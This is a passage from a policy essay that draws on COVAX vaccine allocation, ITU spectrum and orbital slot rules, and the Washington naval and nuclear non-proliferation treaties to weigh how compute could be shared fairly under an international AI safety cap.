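Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) made the main rival proposal, the Fair Priority Model. Their group of 19 ethicists and health researchers included Allen Buchanan, who co-wrote the standard of legitimacy described earlier. The model also has phases, but it ranks countries from the start.

Under the model, doses go first to the countries where each dose would prevent the most years of life lost. Those years are measured against the longest life expectancy observed anywhere, so a death at 30 counts the same in Malawi as in Japan, and more than a death at 80. Suppose that in the earlier example each death prevented saves an average of 10 years in the rich country and 30 in the poor one. A million courses then saves 50,000 years in the rich country and 60,000 in the poor one, so the poor country now comes first. The model thus combines need with priority to the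 worst off, without anyone having to choose a weight for poverty.

Once deaths have fallen to about the level of influenza, the model also counts the poverty and loss of national income that each dose would prevent. Finally, it ranks countries by how fast the virus is spreading, until all of them have enough vaccine to stop it.

Emanuel and colleagues allow a government to keep vaccine doses for its own citizens until each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other. After that, a dose usually does far more good abroad, so the government should release it.

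They argue against population shares on the grounds that equal concern for people does not mean sending equal amounts to countries in different situations. Nobody would distribute HIV drugs by population instead of by how many people have HIV. One complaint is that their model rewards governments that handled the virus badly. They reply that the people at risk often had little say in the response, and that doctors still treat smokers for lung cancer. They also doubt that governments would exaggerate their outbreaks to get more doses, because doing so would drive away tourists and investors.

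*Combatting Covid-19* objects that counting years of life abandons the principle that every person's life has equal value. This is a serious objection, and an 80-year-old could fairly make it. The paper also says the model has little to do with allocation between countries, which seems wrong, since every phase of the model is meant to rank countries.

### The case for equal percentages

When WHO wrote its rules, nobody knew which vaccines would work or where outbreaks would be worst when the doses arrived. WHO argued that with a fixed percentage, every country would know what it would get, and so have a reason to join, and manufacturers could predict demand. Under the Fair Priority Model, a country that had kept the virus out could expect few doses for months, and might reasonably have declined to pay in.

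Emanuel and colleagues themselves accept that population shares may look politically tenable. Manriquez Roa and colleagues interviewed twelve experts in early 2021, who thought the 20 per cent rule had helped persuade a variety of countries to join, including some that paid for their own doses. But the Norwegian and Swiss experts said their countries had joined largely to strengthen their standing in global health, and that the doses were a secondary attraction.

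The argument for equal percentages is strongest for the first 3 per cent, because every country had health workers to protect. It is weaker between 3 and 20 per cent, because a country with few cases could vaccinate its pensioners while hospitals elsewhere turned patients away.

### What happened to the doses

Rich countries bought vaccines directly from manufacturers without waiting for COVAX. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, about as much as COVAX had raised in total by early 2021 for its 92 donor-funded countries. By mid-November 2020, before any Western regulator had approved a vaccine, governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses, just over half of them for high-income countries, which have about 14 per cent of the world's people.

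Britain began vaccinating on 8 December 2020. The first COVAX delivery, 600,000 doses, reached Ghana on 24 February 2021. It came from the Serum Institute of India, the scheme's largest supplier, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. India halted large exports in late March as infections surged at home. By mid-May COVAX had delivered about 65 million doses instead of the roughly 170 million it should have delivered. Indian deliveries to COVAX did not resume until late November.

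*A review on COVID-19 transmission, epidemiological features, prevention and vaccination* reports that 15.5 per cent of the world's people had received a second dose by August 2021. The figure was above 40 per cent in Britain, France and the United States, and below 10 per cent in Zambia, Sudan and Nigeria. By the end of the year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received even a first dose, compared with about three in four in high-income countries.

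COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but it did not reach its first billion until January 2022. When it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion, two years late and after the worst waves had passed. By then, 57 per cent of people in the 92 donor-funded countries had completed a first course, compared with 67 per cent worldwide.

### Which failures belonged to the principle

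Some of the failure came from the allocation rule. In late June 2021 COVAX sent about 530,000 doses to Britain, more than twice as many as it sent to all of Africa that month. Britain had joined and paid, so it was entitled to its percentage regardless of the doses it had bought elsewhere. That October COVAX began sending doses only to participants without enough supply of their own. *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses* describes a similar flaw in several vaccine schemes, where some places started vaccinating low-priority groups before others had finished vaccinating high-priority ones.

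Still, half a million doses is a tiny part of a shortfall that had reached 105 million by May. The Fair Priority Model would have divided COVAX's doses more sensibly, but it would not have given COVAX many more.

Much of the shortfall was due to money arriving too late. By June 2021 donors had pledged $9.6 billion, but governments that had ordered a year earlier were ahead in the queue. Countries buying alone also had less bargaining power. South Africa paid $5.25 a dose for AstraZeneca's vaccine when the European Union paid $2.16, although South Africans had volunteered for its trials. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, so one government's emergency decision stopped most of its supply.

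COVAX did not limit what participants could buy outside it. WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* records that COVAX was meant to serve all 162 of its participants at the time, but many high-income countries made direct contracts with suppliers. Some of the experts whom Manriquez Roa and colleagues interviewed wanted an enforceable limit on such deals. Others said the early orders had sped up vaccine development, which had helped poor countries too. Both could be right, because rich governments could have paid for research and factories without also buying first claim on all the vaccines produced.

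By the end of 2021 more doses were arriving, but many countries lacked the staff, storage and clinics to use them, and misinformation had made people reluctant to get vaccinated. In December poor countries refused more than 100 million donated doses, mostly because the doses were about to expire. Gavi's *COVAX* reports that nearly $1.5 billion was made available for delivery.

### The 2025 Pandemic Agreement

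In May 2025, WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement that is meant to fix the problem of supply. Article 12 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025) covers vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic emergency. Manufacturers that take part must sign binding contracts giving WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their production as they make it. They must donate at least 10 per cent of their production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for WHO at affordable prices.

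WHO would then distribute these doses by public health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries, rather than by population. Because the doses would come from current production, poor countries would not have to wait until richer buyers had finished. But the companies could sell the other 80 per cent to anyone, and the 92 countries that COVAX supplied through donors have about half of the world's people.

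The rules on hoarding are much softer. Governments "should avoid" stockpiles that unnecessarily exceed what they expect to need, and they recognise the importance of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate and temporary. India could plausibly have defended its 2021 export halt on those terms.

In exchange for the doses, manufacturers would get samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. Members must settle the terms in an annex, and the agreement will open for signature only after they adopt that annex, according to the regional health agency PAHO. Talks began in July 2025. In May 2026, members missed their deadline and gave themselves another year.

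*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. African governments want the countries that supply samples and data to keep control of them, and to bind users by contract from the start. The European Union wants to link existing laboratories and databases under common rules. It fears that heavy obligations at the research stage would slow science and lead companies to avoid the system.

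Developing countries care most about the contracts. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly all the regional blocs were calling for binding ones by September. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) covers the November round, where Algeria warned on behalf of African states against "access by design and benefit by convenience". Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries, did not want any country's response to depend on charity.

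Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that samples give poor countries much leverage, since companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. He would impose the duty to share when a company seeks approval to sell its product, because governments have real power over the company then. Pakistan answered in November that finding a sequence somewhere is no substitute for prompt, lawful and traceable access. Love's argument is stronger on enforcement, but his approach depends on governments with large drug markets, and the United States, which has the largest, left WHO in January 2026.

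The November round ended without a text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

### What a need for compute would be

A country that claims compute on the basis of need has to identify a harm that the compute would prevent. A clinic without a radiologist may need a system that reads X-rays, and a farming region may need better flood warnings. These needs call for running AI systems, and would require training a new frontier system only if no existing system could do the job or if its owner refused to provide it. So a country whose hospitals can rely on a good foreign system has a need-based claim to keep using it, but hardly one to train a rival.

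The same reasoning gives frontier states no special right to build. If existing systems already meet the needs of people in California, American companies can't appeal to need when they ask to train something larger. A larger medical model that would save many lives could justify an exception to a ceiling, but the exception would be just as justified for a Brazilian developer. By the logic of the Fair Priority Model, the benefits should go first to the people who would lose the most years of life without them.

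An excluded country could answer that foreign systems serve its people badly, perhaps because they handle its languages poorly or lack information about its crops. This is a good argument for giving it enough compute to adapt existing models, which usually takes far less than training a frontier system. The argument supports modest clusters in many countries, but rarely a frontier training run.

A stronger objection is that access can be withdrawn. In 2021 dozens of countries had agreed to receive doses made in India, but deliveries stopped when India needed the doses itself. A government that hosted data centres for its neighbours might do the same during a shortage or a quarrel. Preventing this would require contracts that outlast a change of government, and probably chips reserved for particular countries. Access is most secure when a country runs a copy of the model on its own machines,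 but a copy is also easier to steal or to strip of its safeguards. For the most dangerous systems, excluded countries may therefore get only remote access, and they would have reason to want something in return for that dependence, such as a vote on the rules.

A government may also say that it needs frontier AI to defend itself against a rival that has it. Every government could make the same claim, so it gives no basis for ranking them, and accepting it under a cap would mean letting them all build frontier AI.

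Ranking countries by need would be harder for compute than for vaccines, because there is no common measure, like years of life lost, of what a chip does. Measuring harm prevented per chip would favour places with electricity, engineers and working hospitals. *Which countries need COVID-19 vaccines the most?* describes one vaccine proposal that would have allocated doses partly by the ability to distribute them. Emanuel and colleagues accept that sending doses to a country that cannot use them is a waste, but add that fairness may require helping that country become able to use them. Compute has an advantage here, because a clinic with a phone connection can use chips in another country.

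A sufficiency threshold looks more workable. Each country could be guaranteed enough compute to run an agreed set of services, for example in health, education and public administration. The guarantee would be better defined by those services than by a number of FLOP, which would soon be out of date. It should also count the compute a country already has, as COVAX at first failed to do with vaccines. The guarantee would have to last, because a safety cap would keep compute scarce on purpose and a country at the back of the queue could stay there. WHO, by contrast, designed its vaccine rules for a temporary shortage, and by 2022 there were more doses than people willing to take them.

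How much frontier states would give up under a guarantee depends on the kind of cap. Under a per-run ceiling, the main question would be who pays for the guarantee. Under a compute budget, the chips for it would have to come out of other countries' shares. Governments have spent sixteen months failing to agree on how to share vaccines that do not exist yet, for a future pandemic. Chips may be harder to share because they already have owners.

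## First come, first served against reserved shares: radio spectrum and satellite orbits

A radio frequency that nobody uses this year is just as good next year, unlike the many donated vaccines that expired before clinics could use them. Governments can therefore reserve frequencies for countries that have no satellites yet. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the world's use of radio, has done so for decades. It also runs a second system that serves whoever asks first.

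### Why frequencies and orbits need rules

Using a frequency does not use it up. When two transmitters send on the same frequency within reach of the same receiver, it picks up a jumble of both, but if one stops, the other comes through as clearly as before. Interference therefore does no lasting damage, unlike overfishing. However, leaving a frequency idle wastes it, whereas fish left uncaught can breed.

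Orbits are scarce for a related reason. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears to stay still and a fixed dish can point at it. Only one ring, the geostationary orbit, allows this. Satellites there that serve the same area on the same frequencies must be two or three degrees apart, which leaves room for about 120 to 180 around the whole ring. Satellites in low orbits move across the sky, so an operator needs hundreds or thousands to keep one overhead, and they can interfere with each other and with geostationary satellites.

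Under Article 44 of the ITU's constitution, frequencies and orbits are "limited natural resources". Members must use them efficiently so that countries may have "equitable access to those orbits and frequencies", taking into account geography and the special needs of developing countries. The article does not define equitable access. The ITU says that efficiency and equity are not always compatible, and it has a separate procedure for each.

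### Filing in order of arrival

Most satellite systems go through the first-come procedure. Companies cannot apply themselves, so a government files on their behalf.

1. The government sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau the planned frequencies, orbit and coverage. The bureau publishes them, and the date it received them fixes the system's place in the queue.
2. The bureau works out which other systems the new one might disturb. The newcomer must then negotiate with every government that filed earlier. Both sides have a duty to look for a solution, but the one that came first has much less to lose if they fail. In many cases a government that does not reply within four months counts as unaffected.
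3. The newcomer notifies the bureau of the final design. If it passes the checks, the bureau records it in the Master International Frequency Register, and later arrivals must avoid interfering with it.
4. The system must be in use within seven years of the original filing. For a geostationary satellite, this means staying at its position for 90 days in a row.

The ITU argues that this procedure fills gaps as real needs arise, without anyone having to forecast them. But it rewards countries that apply early, which takes money, engineers and a ministry that replies to correspondence within four months. It differs slightly from shares based on past use, because a government can get a place in the queue before it has used anything.

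### A reserved position for every state

In 1988 ITU members adopted a plan, now Appendix 30B of their radio treaty, that gives each state an allotment whether or not it has a satellite. An allotment consists of a position in the geostationary orbit, 800 megahertz of spectrum in each direction between ground and satellite, and coverage of the state's own territory. Engineers drew up the plan so that all the allotments could be used at once without unacceptable interference.

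A state that is ready to use its allotment asks the bureau to convert it into a working assignment, after checks against other systems. The state then has eight years to bring the satellite into use. If it misses the deadline, the assignment lapses but the state gets its original allotment back, so it loses only time. A new ITU member can also request an allotment, and the bureau processes that request before others it has not yet examined. Older plans reserve television channels in much the same way.

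### The Bogotá Declaration and Tonga's slots

Before these guarantees existed, seven poorer states tried to claim sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. Colombia, Ecuador, Congo, Zaire, Uganda, Kenya and Indonesia met in Bogotá in December 1976, with Brazil as an observer, and made the claim in the *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976). Under the declaration, placing a satellite in those parts would require their permission, and satellites already there had acquired no rights. The parts above the open sea would belong to mankind in common.

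The obstacle was the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids any state to appropriate outer space. The signatories replied that the orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity and so is not part of outer space. This was a poor argument, because every orbit depends on gravity, and that gravity comes from the whole Earth, not just the countries on the equator. Their complaint about fairness was much better. They said that countries with rockets had already carried out a "technological partition of the orbit", which amounted to national appropriation. The treaty's ban did little for countries that could not reach the orbit, while the first countries to get there kept the best positions.

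Their remedy would also have been arbitrary, since a poor country far from the equator would have gained nothing. Other governments never accepted it. At a radio conference in 1977, the equatorial states formally declared that they were not bound by the conference's decisions on their segments (Space Studies Institute, *SPS International Agreements*). When Colombia raised the matter again nearly forty years later, the United States, Germany, Japan and others stated on the record that they could not recognise such claims (ITU). *Equitable Access To Space* (Oberst, 2002) says nobody took the declaration seriously, but also describes Colombia's later, more modest proposals for equitable access. The reserved plan of 1988 met much of the underlying complaint for every state, not only those on the equator.

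Tonga instead used the existing rules. In 1988 it began filing for sixteen geostationary positions over the Pacific, although it had no satellites and about 100,000 people. A company linked to the royal family planned to rent out the positions for around $2 million a year each. Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that then ran most international satellites, protested that the orbit was not for speculation, and Tonga settled for six. It later quarrelled with Indonesia over one of them.

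Tonga had only done what larger countries did, filing early for more orbital positions than it needed. The positions did not go to waste, because foreign operators paid for them. But the rent went to whoever filed first, and Tonga's neighbours received none of it, though they had as good a claim to the sky over the Pacific.

### Paper satellites

The ITU charges no more for a filing than it costs to process, and gives each member one free filing a year. A place in the queue can be worth millions, so governments have an incentive to file for satellites that may never fly, called paper satellites. Since 1997 the ITU has required filers to name the satellite's manufacturer and launch company and give the dates of their contracts, or have the filing cancelled. In 2002 Oberst still described a flood of paper filings.

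Low-orbit constellations made the problem far larger, because one filing can cover thousands of satellites. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites on behalf of a start-up. Andrew Falle and his co-authors searched the ITU's records in 2023 and found filings for over a million. China has since filed for 244,000, at a time when between 1,300 and 1,900 Chinese-made satellites were in orbit (Forrester (2026), in *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU*). Anyone who wants the same frequencies and orbits must now coordinate with China first, even if China launches nothing. SpaceX, which had more than 9,000 working Starlink satellites at the end of 2025, has asked the American regulator for permission to launch another 100,000 (Jewett (2026), in *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation*).

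Until 2019 an operator could launch a single satellite and keep its rights for thousands more, as Main Engine Cut Off's *ITU Updates Megaconstellations Milestones* (2019) explains. That year's radio conference required operators to have 10 per cent of a constellation in orbit within two years of the end of the seven-year period, 50 per cent within five years and all of it within seven. An operator that misses a milestone keeps rights only in proportion to what it has launched. At the 10 per cent milestone, for example, it may keep rights to at most ten times the number of satellites it has in orbit.

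For China's filing, the milestones imply the following launches, leaving out replacements for satellites that wear out:

| Years after filing | Satellites required in orbit | Launches needed per year since the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 24,400 | 2,700 |
| 12 | 122,000 | 32,500 |
| 14 | 244,000 | 61,000 |

SpaceX launched about 3,000 Starlink satellites in 2025. China could plausibly meet the first milestone and will almost certainly miss the last, so its filing will probably shrink. Meanwhile, rivals must plan around it for nine years. The milestones eventually remove empty claims but do little for a country that wants to enter in the next few years. They also favour rich operators, because a government that files honestly and then struggles to raise money loses its rights just as a speculator does.

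The ITU enforces its deadlines. In July 2026 it refused the satellite company Globalstar an extension for a constellation filed through France, according to SatNews' *ITU Rejects Globalstar Extension Request for French-Licensed HIBLEO Fleet* (2026).

### What is in dispute before the 2027 conference

Governments revise the radio treaty every four years and next meet in Shanghai in 2027. The dispute most relevant to a compute cap concerns the limits on how much power low-orbit satellites may beam towards dishes that point at geostationary ones. One limit applies to each system, rather like a per-run ceiling, and another applies to all systems together, rather like a compute budget. According to slides from a workshop held by IAFI, an Indian telecoms foundation, two large operators already claim 86 per cent of the combined allowance. In 2023 governments agreed to meet regularly to check the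 total and bring it down if it was too high, but they did not agree on how much room to leave for newcomers.

The large low-orbit operators want looser limits because the present ones date from the late 1990s. Geostationary operators fear interference. Governments left the question off the formal agenda for the Shanghai conference, and the American regulator then loosened its own rules in April 2026 (Via Satellite, *China’s Home Field Advantage at WRC-27 Worries US Operators*, 2026). Neenan (2026) reports in *U.S. Finalizes Spectrum Positions Early for WRC* that the American delegation now intends to press for those rules abroad. In *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27*, written for a Washington think tank, Kane and Scherer (2026) support newer sharing rules and worry that China will use its position as host to push rules hostile to American interests.

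Two agenda items matter more to states without constellations: unauthorised transmissions, and equitable access to some of the higher frequencies that new satellites use (Communications Alliance's *Input on Australian positions for satellite-related WRC-27 agenda items*, 2025). The first grew out of complaints such as Iran's that Starlink terminals were operating on its territory without permission. The second reflects developing countries' concern that these frequencies will already be taken, which repeats the Bogotá complaint without the claim to sovereignty (Via Satellite's *Satellite Issues Take Center-Stage at WRC-23*).

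### Auctions

Inside their own borders, many governments now allocate frequencies by willingness to pay, selling licences to the highest bidder instead of handing them out in order of arrival. A phone company that can serve ten million customers with a band will usually outbid one that can serve a million, so the band goes where people value it most, and nobody gains by filing early for frequencies they will not use. The proceeds also go to the public, and in 2021 American phone companies bid $81 billion for a single set of frequencies.

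The argument fails between countries because willingness to pay depends on a bidder's wealth. Those companies paid more than six times Malawi's annual national income. If Malawi's government bid a tenth of that income for compute to run its clinics, an American advertising company could easily outbid it, which would show that the company is richer, not that its use matters more. Economists reply that an auction should only decide who uses the resource, while a separate rule decides who gets the money. A national parliament can set that rule, but no world parliament exists, so an international auction would need a treaty on the proceeds. If the treaty shared them equally per person, it would have much the same effect as Singer's tradable equal shares.

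An auction of a compute budget would also tend to give most of it to the frontier companies, which have the most to gain from very large runs. They might therefore accept a cap more readily, but excluded countries would accept it only in exchange for money.

### How the reserve has fared

The reserved allotments have lasted nearly forty years, which counts in their favour, but few states have benefited much from them. ITU's *Reports Called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) notes that the plan is based on ground dishes 2.7 or 5.5 metres wide, far larger than those most satellite services now use. A state could therefore hold its full legal share and still be unable to offer a service that customers would buy. Seven members had no allotment, mainly because they joined after 1988. In 2019 governments added a special procedure to make access more equitable, but nobody had used it by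 early 2025.

The television plans had a worse problem, because other countries could add satellites around the reserved channels, and for years the rules often treated a government's silence as agreement. The ITU (2023) publishes the margin by which each reserved channel stays within the permitted interference. At the worst point, Uganda's margin fell from 3.6 decibels in 2000 to minus 22 in 2023. On paper, the interference was then more than 150 times stronger than the plan allowed, though some of the registered satellites may not be transmitting. By March 2025 governments had registered 125 extra television networks in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific. Luxembourg had 14 of them, and African states had four, one for Algeria and three for Egypt.

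The 2023 conference fixed some of this. It gave 41 states new or replacement entries in the plans and ruled that anyone who wants to degrade a reserved channel further must first get its owner's explicit agreement (ITU's *Space Plans*). An unused reserve seems to need more protection than one in use, because its owner may not notice the damage for years.

Small states also file on behalf of others. One member of the ITU's council said in 2026 that developing countries often used their free filings to help developed countries (ITU). This is Tonga's business on a smaller scale, and it is hard to object to if the small state gets a fair price. But the operator chooses which government files for it, and may choose the one that scrutinizes it least.

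### Whether a compute reserve could be held, lent or leased

The usual objection to reserved shares is that they leave capacity idle. That objection is weaker for a safety cap, because a chip that nobody has built or switched on cannot train a dangerous system, whereas an idle frequency protects nobody. Holding a reserve would therefore not raise the risk, provided that the cap is low enough to be safe with every reserved share in use. The engineers of 1988 planned for interference on the same basis. If negotiators instead set a total that was safe only because they expected most reserves to stay unused, excluded countries would endanger everyone by using the shares they had been promised, and the frontier states would have a good excuse to stop them.

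The reserve should be a right to a percentage of the current budget, since a right to particular chips would become obsolete, as the 5.5-metre dish did, and much faster. It should also have no deadline. Use-it-or-lose-it rules make sense for orbits because the ITU wants satellites launched. For compute, they would push a country to build a data centre early just to keep its place. Appendix 30B is the better model, because a project that fails loses its assignment but the state keeps its underlying share.

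Lending is riskier, because a company that borrows chips for a training run keeps the model after it returns the chips, whereas a borrowed frequency is unchanged once the satellite stops using it. A country could safely lend its reserve for running existing systems or for training well below the ceiling. If it lent the reserve for frontier training, it would permanently give away a small part of what the cap was meant to control.

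Loans also tend to last. An earlier version of Appendix 30B allowed other users into the reserved frequencies for at most 15 years, without displacing any allotment (ITU). In the television plans, an extra network can get a second 15 years if its design does not change. Thirty years is a very long time in computing. A borrower that had built a data centre around someone else's share would fight to renew the loan, and a small lender might be afraid to refuse. Chip loans would work better with terms of a year or two, written into the treaty so that the lender does not have to demand the chips back.

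Leasing shares for money carries the same risk of pooling as tradable permits, so the ceiling on a single run would have to apply to the company doing the training, no matter whose share it used. Inspectors would also need to monitor the site where the chips are. Otherwise companies would tend to lease from the governments with the weakest oversight, as shipowners do when they register under flags of convenience.

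With those limits, a lease looks worthwhile, mainly because it gives an excluded country something now. A right to compute in 2040 is a weak reason for a government to sign in 2027, and the ITU's record does not show that reserved shares alone keep countries in. Its 194 members have a stronger reason to stay, because a country outside the register has no protection from signals that may drown out its satellites. Even the states that signed the Bogotá Declaration never left. A country with undeclared chips faces no such interference, so a compute reserve would have to be valuable enough by itself to keep countries in.

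## Unequal permission in the name of safety: naval and nuclear treaties

The ITU's plan reserves an orbital position for every state, even one that may never launch a satellite. Some weapons treaties have instead let a few states keep a dangerous capacity while the rest promise to have less of it or none. Their supporters argue that this makes everyone safer, including the states that go without, but seldom claim that it is equal treatment.

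### The case for a short list of holders

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some capacities are so dangerous that each extra state holding one raises the risk of a disaster that would reach everybody.
2. The states that already have one will not give it up soon, and nobody can make them.
3. The smallest number of holders anyone can achieve is therefore the present number.
4. The present holders are at least as fit for the role as any others would be.
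5. They may therefore keep the capacity, and no other state should acquire it.

Scholars disagree about whether more nuclear-armed states mean more danger. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the spread of nuclear weapons might make war rarer, because few governments would attack a country that could retaliate with them. Scott Sagan replied that armed forces have accidents, and that some new nuclear states would lack firm civilian control over their militaries.

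The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the present holders of nuclear weapons are the right ones, because nobody chose them for their fitness. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises a state as a holder if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China first did so about two years before that date, and India about seven years after it. Having built a bomb by then is poor evidence that a state would look after it well.

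Fitness matters because a few careless states can pose a greater risk than a larger number of careful ones. If two holders each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing the disaster, the combined risk is nearly 10 per cent. If five holders each have a 1 per cent chance, it is about 5 per cent.

Defenders can answer that disarming a holder, or replacing it with a better one, may be more dangerous than leaving it alone. That is often true, but it justifies tolerating the present holders' privilege only while ending it would be too dangerous. It does not give them a right to the privilege, and they would owe the others some effort to make ending it safe.

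### Five, five and three

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three navies stop building for ten years and scrap 66 ships, about 1.9 million tons in all. The United States would scrap the most, about 846,000 tons.

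The treaty of February 1922 limited each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The official text, published by the UK Foreign Office (1924), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which gave the first three powers a ratio of 5:5:3. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The powers combined a ceiling on each ship, much like a per-run ceiling on compute, with a fixed budget for each navy.

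Hughes based the ratio on the navies' existing strength, including ships under construction. Japanese experts counted differently and put their navy at about 70 per cent of the American total instead of 60. The difference mattered to them for more than prestige, because Japanese planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. If Japan had 70 per cent, the American navy would be only 1.43 times (10/7) as strong and would fall short, but if Japan had 60 per cent, it would be 1.67 times (10/6) as strong and could expect to win.

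The chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60 per cent because of the cost of a building race and the value of good relations with the United States, according to the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records' *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*. In return, he obtained Article XIX (copy at the National Library of New Zealand), under which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to leave their fortifications and naval bases as they were. This covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet sent against Japan would have to cross the Pacific without a strong base at the far end, so Japan was stronger in its own waters than the 60 per cent ratio alone would indicate.

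### Why Japan left

Part of the Japanese navy never accepted the bargain. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, used Japanese naval records to trace growing opposition among officers, particularly on the Naval General Staff, to the arms limits that the Navy Ministry had accepted. The dispute peaked with the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which extended limits to smaller warships. Japan obtained nearly 70 per cent of the American tonnage in those classes overall, but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, which mattered most to its planners. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, signed over the General Staff's objections. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year. By 1934 the navy had forced many of the treaty's supporters into retirement.

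Japan then demanded the same maximum for every major navy. When Britain and the United States refused, it gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the close of 1936. Saito said in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Hull (1934) expressed American regret in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

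Historians disagree about how far the ratio drove Japan out of the naval treaties. Asada's evidence suggests that resentment of the ratio mattered, as did the officers who built careers on that resentment. Stephen Pelz, in *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974), puts more weight on the navy's wish to dominate the western Pacific. Emily Goldman argues in *Sunken Treaties* (1994) that the limits held while the powers had a political settlement over China and the Pacific, and failed once that settlement was gone. Hall, in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936* (1982), likewise places the later failures in the context of rivalry between Britain and the United States, and then of threats from Japan and Germany.

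Timing favours the strategic explanation. Japanese officers already resented the ratio in 1922, but by 1934 Japan had also seized Manchuria and announced that it was leaving the League of Nations. In March 1934 the US Congress authorised building the fleet up to its treaty limits, after letting it fall well below them. Japanese designers also hoped to gain from battleships far above the 35,000-ton limit, which the Americans would struggle to match because their ships had to fit through the Panama Canal. France also had a grievance, as its allowance was a third of Britain's and no larger than Italy's, but it gave no such notice.

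Strategy alone does not explain why Japan gave up a good deal, though. The naval-history blog Naval Gazing (2018) points out that the treaty allowed Japan far more tonnage than it could have sustained in an open race, as the 1940s showed. A dispassionate planner might have kept a limit that held back a much richer rival. Japan's wider ambitions probably made the break possible, and years of anger at the ratio had probably driven out the officers who could have explained its advantages.

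### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, gives most states a limit of zero nuclear weapons. In exchange for renouncing them and accepting inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, these states get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear-armed parties to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and the agenda of the 2026 review conference (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) repeats that promise.

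Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) thus accepted a duty to work towards giving up their privilege, but the article sets no deadline or numerical targets and provides for no inspections.

The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), including North Korea, whose exit the UN has not formally settled. North Korea is the only one of the 186 members barred from having nuclear weapons that has them. India, Israel and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty. The only other UN member that never joined is South Sudan, which became independent in 2011. Together with the five members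 allowed to have nuclear weapons, this makes nine nuclear powers. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s.

Other factors explain some of the treaty's success. Many members never wanted a bomb, which fits Barrett's point that states happily join treaties that ask little of them. The United States had promised to protect Germany and Japan. South Korea and Taiwan worked towards a bomb in the 1970s and stopped under American pressure. A compute cap would exclude many countries that have no such protector.

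North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, after inspectors asked to see sites it wanted to hide, it gave the three months' notice that Article X requires, then suspended the notice one day before it ran out. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and needed to give only the one remaining day of notice. It tested a bomb in 2006. Its plutonium came from a reactor complex it had described as peaceful, so membership had done little to slow its weapons program, and the exit clause had placed almost no burden on it.

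Iran has so far found it more useful to stay in the treaty. DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) reports that Iran has about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons, and that inspectors could not verify where much of it was after American and Israeli strikes in June 2025. Iran then suspended inspectors' access. In the weeks before the 2026 conference, a member of its parliament introduced a bill to leave the treaty, according to Flatoff's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (2026). Analysts told DW that threatening to leave gives Iran more leverage than leaving would, because three months' notice would give its enemies time to strike again. One added that leaving could make civilian nuclear cooperation with Russia harder.

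Governments can draw opposite lessons from Iran. Those that fear Iran see that the right to peaceful nuclear energy let a treaty member get most of the way to a bomb. Those that sympathise with it see that a recognised nuclear-weapon state bombed sites that were open to inspection, and may wonder what protection a member gets for allowing inspections.

### India's complaint and its exemption

India refused to sign because the treaty permanently divided states by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before a cutoff date, and required little of the states allowed to keep their weapons. Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to the Indian prime minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, shortly after India's second round of tests. India also had security motives. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb two years later, early enough to qualify as a nuclear-weapon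 state under the treaty.

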